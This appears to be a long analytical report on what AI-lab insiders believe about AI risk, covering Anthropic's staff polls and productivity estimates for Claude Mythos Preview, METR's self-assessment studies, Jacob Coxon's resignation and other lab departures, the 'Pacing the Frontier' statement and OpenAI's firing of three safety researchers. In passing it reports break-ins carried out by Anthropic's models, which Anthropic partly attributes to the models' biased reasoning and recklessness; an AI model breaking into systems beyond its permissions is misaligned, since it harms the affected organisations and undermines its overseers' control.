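
In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it held back because of its hacking abilities. By then the company had rewritten its threshold so that a model crosses it if it can either replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. The second test partly answers METR's objection about full automation, because a model can meet it without replacing anyone.

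Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a staff poll that still concerned entry-level researchers. One of 18 participants thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for such a researcher, and four thought the model had a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on its scaffolding.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| System card | February 2026 | April 2026 |
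| Staff polled | 16 | 18 |
| Already a replacement for an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 |
| Could be one within three months | 3 (likely) | 4 (50% chance) |
| Everyone else | 11 | 13 |
| Whom Anthropic questioned further | The five with the higher answers | Nobody |
| Result as published | 0 of 16, with the first answers given separately | 1 and 4 of 18 |

Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it talked to the five, as they had the previous time, but it didn't do so. METR would soon criticise such follow-up conversations for pushing answers in one direction. Leaving the answers alone at least gave readers a better idea of the disagreement.

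Five people took the more alarming view in each poll, although Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a much more capable model than Opus 4.6. The samples were small and may have included different people, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Staff may also raise their idea of what a junior researcher does as models get better at the parts of the job that staff can measure, but the published numbers can't show which explanation is right.

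The staff agreed much more about the model's faults. In both polls they mentioned trouble managing ambiguous week-long tasks, a poor grasp of the organisation's priorities and a lack of "taste", the sense of which solution is simple and good. Several respondents to the Opus 4.6 poll thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job. It sometimes finished a week of junior work in under a day with some hand-holding, but fixing its other weaknesses would take a lot of effort. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how much three months of engineering could fix.

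Anthropic later published more detail on its Mythos Preview survey in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, reads it as showing that most respondents did not expect a full replacement, were almost evenly split on whether the model would manage ambiguous week-long tasks, and thought it would probably manage week-long tasks with a clear scope. A yes-or-no answer about "replacement" leaves out these distinctions.

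The poll was not decisive this time. Anthropic said it reached its conclusion mainly because it had used the model extensively and the model did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. This was the Responsible Scaling Officer's qualitative judgment, based on talking to employees and watching them work. Anthropic called the judgment informed but admitted that its basis was "inherently difficult" to make legible to others, and that it was less confident in the conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. An outsider who deferred to Anthropic in April was relying on one official's interpretation of what colleagues said and did, and those colleagues did not all agree.

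Anthropic also had evidence that staff can overestimate a model. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. When Anthropic investigated, it found that either the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had followed up only on the positive claims. The check would therefore have missed any real contribution that staff had overlooked.

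### How much faster do staff think they work?

Anthropic also asked how much its models increased productivity. The 16 respondents on Opus 4.6 estimated gains of 30% to 700%, or 1.3 to 8 times as much work. The mean was 152% and the median 100%.

Some of that range must reflect real differences, because a model that writes code helps a programmer more than it helps someone who spends the week in meetings. The question is also vague. That same month, Amodei said on a podcast that coding models gave a speed-up of perhaps 15–20%. He meant total factor productivity, which covers the whole process of making progress, including computing power, so he and a researcher who feels twice as productive could both be right.

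For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the geometric mean of the answers was "on the order of 4×" compared with having no AI. A geometric mean gives very high answers less weight than an ordinary average does. The figure came from a 130-person Slack poll, according to a survey paper by METR (2026). Anthropic wrote that it took the number seriously and that the number matched the company's own experience.

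*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a reply from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, complained that outsiders could not tell what the 4× meant. On one natural reading, the AI was worth as much to Anthropic as having its employees do everything, from writing code to sitting in meetings, four times as fast without it. The post called this very unlikely and gave a guess of about 1.55 for the true figure. It also suggested that Anthropic employees who had considered the question in some detail would say something closer to 1.5 than 4.

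On a weaker reading, last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This can be true even if the company gains much less, because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher who has a model build an interactive dashboard in an hour may have saved two days on something that was worth only ten minutes of their time.

The danger depends heavily on how the number is read. If employees worked four times as fast in the stronger sense, the author would cut his median estimate of the time until AI can fully automate coding from four years to about 1.3 years. Anthropic concluded that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled. It estimated that doubling the pace through this channel would take an uplift of about 40×, roughly ten times what was observed.

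Redwood's author disputed this with a simple model in which the rate of AI research depends on labour and computing power:

research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If labour speeds up fourfold and computing power stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. He assumes that two-thirds of AI progress comes from research into better algorithms and the rest from larger training runs, which these employees do not speed up. Overall progress is then ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times as fast. To double it, employees would have to work about 5.3 times as fast, not 40 times.

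He was unsure of the exponent on labour and thought that anything from 0.3 to 0.7 was somewhat plausible. At 0.7, a fourfold speed-up is enough to double the pace of progress. At 0.3, doubling it takes a speed-up of about 21 times, which is only half of what Anthropic's estimate implies. So the exponent alone can't explain the gap between the two estimates. Anthropic may have a different model of progress that it has not published, or its survey may not measure labour speed at all, in which case the 40× has no clear meaning. METR found in November that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in pace. This fits Redwood's estimate better than Anthropic's, though it measures something narrower than overall progress.

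### Whether people can judge this at all

The best evidence on self-assessment comes from METR's experiments with programmers. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Fortune reported that the developers expected AI to speed them up. They took 19% longer with it, yet thought it had made them roughly a fifth faster, an average overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

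METR then tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. According to METR (2026), ten of the original developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI, while 47 new recruits were 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include no speed-up, running from 38% faster to 9% slower for the original developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new recruits.

METR considers these results unreliable because the most enthusiastic users of AI had begun to avoid the study. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR thinks the true speed-up in early 2026 was probably larger than it measured, but can't say by how much.

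The trial shows that skilled people who use a tool every day can be wrong about whether it helps them. Subtracting 40 points from whatever Anthropic's staff report would be a mistake, though, because the trial took place a year before Mythos Preview and covered people working on their own open-source projects. The error may also run in the opposite direction from the flaws in the Opus 4.6 poll. Staff who overrate AI would tend to say too readily that it can replace a colleague, whereas the poll's wording and follow-up made that answer less likely. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

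METR's later survey of 349 technical workers, conducted from February to April 2026, supports the same conclusion. The median respondent said AI let them work three times as fast but produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident both had exaggerated.

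The survey's sample was far from random, and about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR's researchers lean towards thinking that colleagues who knew about the earlier trial had corrected for their own optimism, though they accept that those colleagues might have overcorrected. If the first explanation is right, two equally well-informed people at a lab could give very different estimates because one of them has read about how wrong such estimates tend to be.

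The critics disagree on whom a lab should ask. METR recommends managers and people who study productivity, who are closer to deciding what AI is worth to the company. The Redwood critique favors employees who have thought hard about the different meanings of uplift, and puts less weight on an unbiased sample. Anthropic's poll on Opus 4.6 instead included more ordinary users. Each choice would probably produce a different "insiders' view" from the same workforce.

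### Later models and other labs

Anthropic's judgment in June was firmer. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, the company put the model "well below" its human engineers in AI research and said that the model's abilities were on the expected trend. METR's own testing was consistent with this. Anthropic's evidence included examples of the model's failures compared with human researchers, an index of its abilities over time and internal measures of how much AI was speeding up research. An evaluator can check these more easily than an opinion, though the company still chose what to show.

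METR was less sure that the mid-July models were still below the company's early warning threshold.

Other labs offer little to compare with these polls. When METR listed earlier surveys of how much AI helps engineers and researchers like those at the big companies, the only system cards it cited were Anthropic's. OpenAI's figures on research acceleration do not show whether its researchers agree about what AI agents can replace. METR wants to repeat its own survey inside the major AI companies, asking the same questions at each, which would show whether staff at one lab are more alarmed than staff at another.

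## What do departing and protesting staff disagree with their employers about?

People who resign in protest choose which disagreement to raise, unlike the staff Anthropic polled, who answered a question the company had chosen. The most widely read resignation so far was not prompted by a belief that AI is more dangerous than the employee's bosses think, though that is a natural assumption about people who resign in protest.

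### Coxon's charges against two labs

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from large amounts of text. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

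Press accounts disagree about when Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and how long he had worked there. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, dated the announcement to Monday. It came on 8 September, a Tuesday, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Fortune's headline on another version of Huamani's report, *Gambling with our lives* (2026), credited Coxon with three years at "the lab". He had claimed three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and he told Axios that he had spent only four months at Anthropic (*Scoop*, 2026). The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, repeats claims that he joined in July and that he stayed six weeks, neither of which fits four months. On any of these accounts, he knew OpenAI much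 better than Anthropic.

According to Nolan, he thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but not fake. He also thought private companies should not decide on their own to develop such systems.

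Coxon's case against Anthropic was mostly a prediction. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing their models. He also said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that the July break-in at Hugging Face helped spur Coxon to speak out, though he stressed that the problem was broader.

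Coxon suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary. He also wrote that the endgame "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its office chat program).

### How his colleagues and employer replied

The next day Evan Hubinger replied that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" In the same post he gave his estimate of over 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He believed the company was "trying its best" but was not clearly on track to find one.

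Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that the more senior they are, the more they worry. He thought they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. He wrote that developers have methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but none that robustly aligns them, and that the closest thing to a plan is to make AIs good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

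Hubinger and Marks did not repeat the charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and neither resigned. Marks said he works there because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. He and Coxon described the danger and the race in much the same way but drew opposite conclusions about where to work.

An estimate of 10% does not require inside knowledge, either. Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, and at 10% when asked specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. Most of those researchers had never seen a frontier lab's unreleased models, although Hubinger's figure is more alarming than theirs because it covers only ten years.

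Anthropic defended its safeguards without disputing the danger. A spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, City AM reported in *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also cited its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and its policy on when to slow development. OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the moment called for "extreme caution", and two days before Coxon's posts he had backed both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Yet on the day Coxon resigned, Nolan writes, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.

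Five days after the resignation, Dario Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." That same day CBS News published *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview in which he said "We need to slow down". But in an essay the day before, he had written that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The blogger paddo, writing the day after the essay, concluded that Amodei agreed about the problem but wanted to keep control of the solution, and that his agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". It was too early to know what would change, but paddo was right that Coxon's temporary ban and Amodei's pacing are different policies.

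Open disagreement from insiders was mostly about the remedy. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, for example, had written in July of being "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight to make sure "we don't pause forever", but still supported a coordinated change of pace. paddo found nobody senior at either lab who said Coxon was wrong. This is weak evidence that they agreed, because an employee who found Coxon's fears overblown had little to gain by arguing with a post that over 100 million people had seen.

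The clearest challenge to Coxon's reading of the evidence came from outside the labs. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents", and that better security might be the more attainable place to start. Anthropic had taken a similar view in July, when it described three break-ins by its models as operational failures more than alignment failures. In the week Coxon left, after finding a fourth break-in, Anthropic put more weight on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness.

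### Earlier resignations

Lichtenberg counts Coxon's as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the frontier labs since 2023. The earlier complaints varied more than the headlines suggested.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman publicly agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike then joined Anthropic, another AI developer, so he was not objecting to building advanced AI as such.

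Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left in the same week. Lichtenberg places his departure in the context of disputes over how much priority to give safety, which followed the board's brief removal of Altman the previous November. But in his farewell post, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He made no public complaint, so counting his exit as a protest requires inferring his reasons.

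Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that April, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. In June he told the New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. He also said that he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed.

Kokotajlo was one of the 13 current and former staff who signed the "right to warn" letter that month. They listed risks up to human extinction and noted that the AI companies had acknowledged them. They objected to the lack of oversight, arguing that the companies had financial reasons to avoid it and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from raising concerns. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to silence criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous channel to boards, regulators and independent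 experts, and to tolerate open criticism. They also wanted protection for staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

In January 2025 Steven Adler announced that he had left OpenAI the previous November after four years of safety work. He was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and called a race to AGI "a very risky gamble". He wrote that no lab had a solution to alignment, and that racing faster made it less likely that anyone would find one in time. He also thought that even a lab that wanted to be responsible would feel pressure to speed up if its rivals were willing to cut corners. In 2026 Marks gave nearly the same explanation of the race.

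Mrinank Sharma, one of two more researchers who left in February 2026, had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since early 2025 and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, according to Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", which he blamed on "a whole series of interconnected crises" and not just AI or bioweapons, according to the fuller passage quoted in Gizmodo. He complained that at Anthropic he had seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions", and that staff constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", as *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First* quotes him. In the published passages, he names no decision in which that happened.

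Zoë Hitzig's complaint was much more specific and concerned advertising, not extinction. She wrote in the New York Times that she had "deep reservations about OpenAI's strategy" of advertising in ChatGPT. People tell the chatbot about their medical fears and relationship problems, and BBC News reported her argument that advertising built on that record could be used to manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands.

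### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The largest collective statement by lab staff, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, was much less confrontational. It said that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. It argued that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace development across the whole frontier. It asked for US help in building those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

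Of the 1,134 signatories in the copy that akrolsmir saved that day, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 elsewhere. The programmer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324. Besides Pachocki and Amodei, the senior signers included Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Amodei's co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Sutskever also signed. Mowshowitz noted that xAI's staff were conspicuously absent.

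According to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because it is the number of signers from anywhere in Google divided by DeepMind's headcount. The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI fits Coxon's claim that OpenAI's staff take the stakes less seriously. It could also mean that OpenAI employs more people in jobs far from research, or that the organisers had more friends at Anthropic.

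Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so it is hard to call it a protest against them. Anthropic pointed out that its chief executive had signed it, and OpenAI agreed that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The following day Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

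The agreement was broad partly because the wording committed nobody to a view of the danger. Mowshowitz, who supported the statement, thought this was deliberate and wise, since people could sign without believing that it was time to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought signatories had committed to too little. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean the recent break-ins or the end of humanity, depending on the reader.

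Micah Carroll and his colleague McCoy could therefore sign the same text, although McCoy opposes stopping and Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development".

Staff have also pressed their employers over politics. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that OpenAI researchers had criticised. Employees told her that they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, though a company spokesperson credited the change to what OpenAI was seeing in its own technology. On 1 October the company fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi took the firings as a sign of how much dissent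 OpenAI would tolerate, but the company cited a breach of trust, and she does not report what the three believed about AI risk.

### Sorting the complaints

Staff can disagree with their lab about how large the risk is, whether its safeguards are adequate, or whether it should keep building. The table groups complaints by their main point.

| Who | When | Complaint | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety came second to products | Safeguards |
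| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | May 2024 | None in public | None |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Left April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly near AGI | Safeguards |
| "Right to warn" signatories | June 2024 | Too little oversight, and staff not free to speak | Safeguards |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI | January 2025 | Labs are racing without a solution to alignment | Keeping building |
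| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | Pressure to set aside what matters most | Safeguards, loosely |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising could manipulate users | Safeguards for users |
| "Pacing the Frontier" signatories | July 2026 | No tools exist for slowing down together | Keeping building |
| Jacob Coxon, on OpenAI | September 2026 | Staff have not absorbed the stakes | Size of the risk |
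| Jacob Coxon, on Anthropic | September 2026 | It understands the danger and races anyway | Keeping building |
| Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, Anthropic (both stayed) | September 2026 | No reliable way to align superintelligence | Safeguards |

Only Coxon's charge against OpenAI is about the size of the risk. Even then, he was describing how seriously staff take the stakes, and he gave no probability to compare with theirs.

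The few published numbers also suggest that critics and leaders often see the danger similarly. Hubinger's "over 10%" and Amodei's 25% are compatible, given their different definitions. Coxon signed the same statement as Amodei, Pachocki and Hubinger six weeks before he resigned. Altman conceded Leike's point in 2024 and, by Kokotajlo's account, had already agreed with him in private. When a leader accepts a critic's description of the danger but carries on as before, their remaining disagreement is about conduct.

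Kokotajlo is the main exception. His 70% is nearly three times Amodei's figure, for an event about as loosely defined, and he probably judged OpenAI's conduct more harshly because he thought much more was at stake. Sorting people by their complaints can hide this kind of disagreement, and so can the words they use. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 60% can both truthfully say that AI could kill everyone. Soares thought the experts behind such statements were split between estimates of 2–20% and estimates above 90%. Adler, Leike, Sharma and Coxon published no number with their complaints, so nobody can tell which group they belong to.

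### Why people with the same estimate can part ways

A single p(doom) doesn't show whether the risk would rise or fall if a lab stopped building, which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to stay. Suppose Amodei and Coxon both put the chance of catastrophe at 25% if Anthropic keeps building. Amodei might think it would rise to 30% if Anthropic stopped and left the field to less careful companies. Coxon might think it would fall to 20%, because one lab's exit would ease the race and push governments to act. Anthropic should then continue if Amodei is right and stop if Coxon is right, even though they agree about the current danger. Neither man has published such numbers, but Coxon's remark about excessive paranoia fits this kind of disagreement.

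Disagreement over whether to keep building is therefore partly about risk, specifically about what rivals and governments would do. Access to Anthropic's unreleased models reveals little about that, and a diplomat who knows the Chinese government may judge it better than a pretraining researcher can. Insiders' access is a much weaker reason to defer to them on this question than on what the models can do.

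Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the probability of catastrophe. Coxon objected that a private company had no right to decide to launch the endgame, a view someone could hold with a p(doom) of 1%.

### What a resignation is evidence of

Resignations are mostly poor evidence that the person leaving thinks the risk is higher than their employer does. Hitzig resigned over advertising, Sutskever gave no complaint, and Leike moved to another company that builds the same technology. Yann LeCun is the former insider who differs most clearly from the other labs' leaders about the size of the risk, and he thinks it is smaller. Staff who stay may also disagree with their company. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, though he believes it has no plan for its central problem.

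An outsider can learn more about how a lab behaves from a resignation when the person describes something they saw. Leike complained that his team at OpenAI struggled for computing power, and an evaluator with access to the records could have checked this. Sharma's remarks about pressure are much harder to check, and Coxon's warning about cut corners concerned things he had not yet seen happen.

The amount of attention a resignation gets does not show how much weight it deserves. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo, while Lichtenberg gives about 6.1 million for Leike's and roughly 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was readier to listen in 2026, after a year of anger about data centres. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible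 simply because people keep hearing it. Adler had already done four years of safety work at OpenAI when he made much the same argument about the race, twenty months before Coxon.

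## Do insiders' public statements show what they believe?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he claimed that senior people at the labs admit to more fear in private than to the press. If he is right, their published risk estimates are lower than what they believe, and leaders agree with their critics more than they say publicly. But reporters tend to prefer frightening quotations to calm ones, which distorts the public record in the other direction.

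### Shares and exit agreements

Lab staff usually own shares in their employer, so they can lose money by giving a warning that scares investors. Joe Carlsmith, who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character at Anthropic, acknowledged this problem in his post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable with Anthropic's shares falling, but recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A commenter asked why he was taking shares at all, since someone who evaluates Claude should not lose huge sums by concluding that more training is unsafe. Carlsmith also showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, though he wrote that he spoke only for himself.

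Donating shares only partly removes an insider's financial conflict of interest. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026) recalls that when he was joining Anthropic in 2022, a recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his equity to donations. He could not quite tell whether the job depended on agreeing. Someone who makes that pledge has less to gain personally from a high valuation, but the causes they care about have more to gain.

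OpenAI used to discourage criticism from former staff more directly. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose his. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the provision embarrassed him. The company dropped the promise from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

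In late 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that only such mutual agreements still contained non-disparagement terms. It added that its confidentiality clauses "could impact some forms of public disclosure" but did not restrict reports made internally or to regulators, so on paper its staff can tell regulators more than they can tell the public. One other company gave the same answer, and another said it used no such restrictions.

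Confidentiality also affects what former staff choose to write about. Vendrov favoured emotionally intense moments partly because sharing them would not violate the spirit of the agreements he had signed. His readers learn about a surprise visit from a sushi chef and a colleague's popular massage therapist but very little about what the models could do, so memoirs like his are better evidence of the mood at a lab than of the risk from AI.

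### The OpenAI dismissals

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety team members OpenAI fired around 1 October 2026, had been unusually open about their views. On 10 September Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The next day Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang had warned of the danger of speeding towards recursive self-improvement.

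OpenAI said the three safety team members it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They denied it in a four-page letter. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he did it.

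The other two report different reasons. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked company secrets (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Wang says she was told the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access for work, and says she asked IT to remove it once she no longer needed it.

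OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its rules more than once, and the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader told staff in a memo that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns" and agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators inside the company.

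Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. The timing somewhat supports OpenAI, which let the three criticise it openly for weeks. It would also be odd to fire people for their opinions and then endorse their recommendations. But a company that wanted to discourage contact with outside evaluators could do both, and OpenAI's refusal to give specifics makes that suspicion hard to dismiss.

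Whichever account is true, colleagues who stayed have reason to be careful, because they know that three outspoken people lost their jobs but not what those people did wrong. The letter described current staff as "afraid to speak". That claim comes from people with a grievance, but it is easy to believe. If OpenAI's employees sound calmer after October, outsiders should hesitate to conclude that they are less worried. This caution could do the most harm in conversations with METR and similar organisations, where insiders can discuss evidence as well as opinions.

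### Fear in private

Coxon is the main public source for the claim that executives hide their fear, and outsiders can't check what they told him. The claim does fit Samuel Marks's remark that more senior people worry more.

The events of that week offer better evidence. paddo reports that Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies to Coxon a preference cascade, in which people who have kept a belief to themselves reveal it once they see others doing so. Evan Hubinger posted his estimate of over 10% the day after Coxon's thread, and Balesni posted the same figure a day later. Neither man is likely to have formed his view of human extinction in those two days. Public statements became more alarming, but the beliefs behind them probably changed very little.

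The 267 anonymous signatures on the July statement on pacing AI, nearly a quarter of the first day's total, are a cruder measure of caution. Some of these signatories may have feared strangers online or future employers more than their current ones. But the statement was mild, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so more people would probably have withheld their names from a sharper criticism of the companies. We can't learn anything from the list about staff who think the danger is overblown, because nobody offered them a statement to sign.

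The most sought-after researchers have less reason to keep quiet than other staff. According to Curi, some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the labs largely let them post what they like about the AI race. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep these researchers. Programme managers and junior engineers have far less leverage, so the public debate over-represents the views of a small, very well-paid group, who may also have the most money at stake.

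### Is the alarm exaggerated?

People who leave a lab because they fear AI could cause extinction have a reason to say so publicly, while those who leave for better pay or out of boredom seldom explain their views on extinction. A list of public departures will therefore overrepresent worried people, even if each of them is sincere.

News coverage then makes insiders' statements sound stronger than they were. In the summary of The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*, an Anthropic "safety researcher" warns that "his company believes" AI could kill all humans within a decade. The researcher, Coxon, worked on pretraining, and the phrase about killing all humans was Hubinger's. Stanciuc pointed out that Hubinger had given a personal estimate, not a company forecast. She added that plenty of serious researchers put the figure far lower, some at effectively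 zero, but few outlets would write a headline about a lab employee who doesn't expect a catastrophe.

A more cynical objection is that the warnings are advertising, because claiming that a product might end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which appeals to investors. Coxon anticipated this charge in his thread, writing "This is not a marketing stunt."

His finances are mostly consistent with what he says. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their shares vest, and he left after four, as he explained in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He could have waited two months, collected the shares and published the same thread. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so a general boom in AI would benefit him, but accusing that company of gambling with people's lives seems unlikely to raise its share price. The Information suggested that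 his warning might complicate Anthropic's coming share offering.

Coxon planned for publicity. According to paddo, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that discuss AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Paddo considers this an ordinary press embargo. It shows that Coxon wanted an audience, as someone who thinks the world is in danger would.

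His case doesn't rule out financial motives for everyone else. Axios notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had presumably already received their shares, so leaving cost them less. Executives still hold theirs. The theory that insiders' statements are marketing fits some statements better than others. A forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could help a company that hopes to build one sell shares. Hubinger's admission that his company has no plan for aligning superintelligence is much harder to explain as a sales pitch.

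### Who joins and who stays

Even if every insider spoke honestly, their views would differ from those a random group of people would form after seeing the same evidence. Someone who is nearly certain that building superintelligence means extinction may refuse to work for a company that is trying to build it. Someone who thinks the current approach will never get there may prefer to work on something else. Kokotajlo, with his 70%, and Yann LeCun hold two of the most extreme positions among the people discussed so far, and both are former insiders. Two people are too few to prove that people at the extremes tend to leave, but they fit that pattern.

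Social pressure can also narrow the range of views insiders express, and at Anthropic it seems to have discouraged people from saying they weren't worried about existential risk. Vendrov describes a lunch in the company's early days at which someone remarked that they were all there because they worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. There was an awkward pause, and the subject changed. Vendrov himself had doubts about whether the company's alignment research would work on more powerful systems, but he suppressed them because he could not win the arguments. He stresses that he was one junior employee, writing from memory about a few months at a company of some forty people.

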